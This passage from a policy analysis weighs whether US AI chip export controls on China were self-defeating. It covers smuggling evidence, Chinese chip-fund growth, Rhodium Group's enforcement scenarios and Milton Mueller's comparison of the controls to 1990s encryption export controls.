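The public figures for 2026 would therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. Some of the rest may have arrived in earlier years, and Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar mismatch in older data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Large-scale smuggling is the most plausible explanation, but customs figures don't give a reliable count because they don't show a chip's model, whether anyone had a license for it, or who used it.

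Smuggling counts both for and against the claim that the policy was self-defeating. It suggests that Chinese chips have not yet replaced American ones, since people don't usually pay smugglers when they can buy something better at home. But it also makes the controls less effective. The worst outcome for defenders of the policy would be controls that frighten Beijing into building its own chip industry and still let most of the American chips through.

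### The missing comparison

No one can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, but its government wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. The main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. Mueller cites the 2024 round, worth about $47 billion, as part of Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. The second round was about 47% larger than the first, and the third about 69% larger than the second, so funding was already growing before the controls and grew somewhat faster afterward. But the second round came after Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei, so only the first gives much idea of what Beijing would have spent without US pressure.

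The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Huawei would probably have made many more AI chips after 2022 even if its customers could have bought H100s. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that reached Huang's conclusion. To establish that conclusion, a study would have to separate the effect of the controls from the effects of the AI boom and the older industrial policy.

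Leaks also make the defenders' case hard to test. When a Chinese company does well, defenders can say that the controls were sound but badly enforced, so no result could prove them wrong. The November 2026 rule allows a fairer test if BIS enforces it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) models how enforcement might affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. In 2027, the United States would have six times as much if Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, and twelve times as much if it instead stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses.

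| American advantage in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The objection to the controls is that they push China from the table's left column into the right one. If strict enforcement did that, while a more generous policy kept China's industry weak, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. On Rhodium's numbers, then, even a very large push toward self-sufficiency would only cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030. After that it could more than cancel the benefit, since Chinese factories would keep producing. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's lost revenue and the leverage Washington would lose over companies that no longer needed American chips.

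Patel and colleagues give that leverage more weight. They argue that when Chinese companies rent chips outside China, American companies get the profits and the United States can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly. Renting also gives China slightly less reason to use its own chips. Although they worry about the damage tight controls could do, they support some restrictions and think that "Biden style diffusion rules make the most sense".

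### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argued in November 2026 that controls on computing power cannot work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. The controls have already spread from fast chips to slightly slower ones, then to third countries and rented computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes extending them to the use of AI models by also restricting "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom".

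Mueller compares this to the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption as a weapon and tried to control its export. Businesses and civil society forced it to back down, which he says made the internet more secure and led to American leadership in the field. He thinks AI is likewise an information system with mostly civilian uses, and that its development has no end point.

Rhodium's work does not address Mueller, but it can serve as a reply to him. It finds that Washington has to close loopholes whether it restricts chips or sells access to them, because it gets little leverage from selling chips that buyers can smuggle. On this view, closing a loophole is ordinary maintenance. BIS has also loosened some controls, dropping the national caps and the control on model weights in November. Mueller's comparison to encryption fits chips poorly, because anyone can copy software, while making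 a new AI chip takes a factory and scarce memory. The comparison fits rented computing and model outputs much better, because they cross borders as data. The controls are now growing in those areas, so his warning deserves more attention than it would have in 2022.

He also blames the idea of a race on fears of an all-powerful superintelligence. He says the philosopher Nick Bostrom promoted those fears and the effective altruism movement institutionalized them. The evidence about chips cannot show whether he is right about this, because a hawk could have misjudged China's response as easily as an effective altruist.

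Results can at most show whether an official's stated reason was sensible. Biden administration officials had expected China to have few AI chips to export, and two years later Huawei was raising prices in China because it could not get enough memory.
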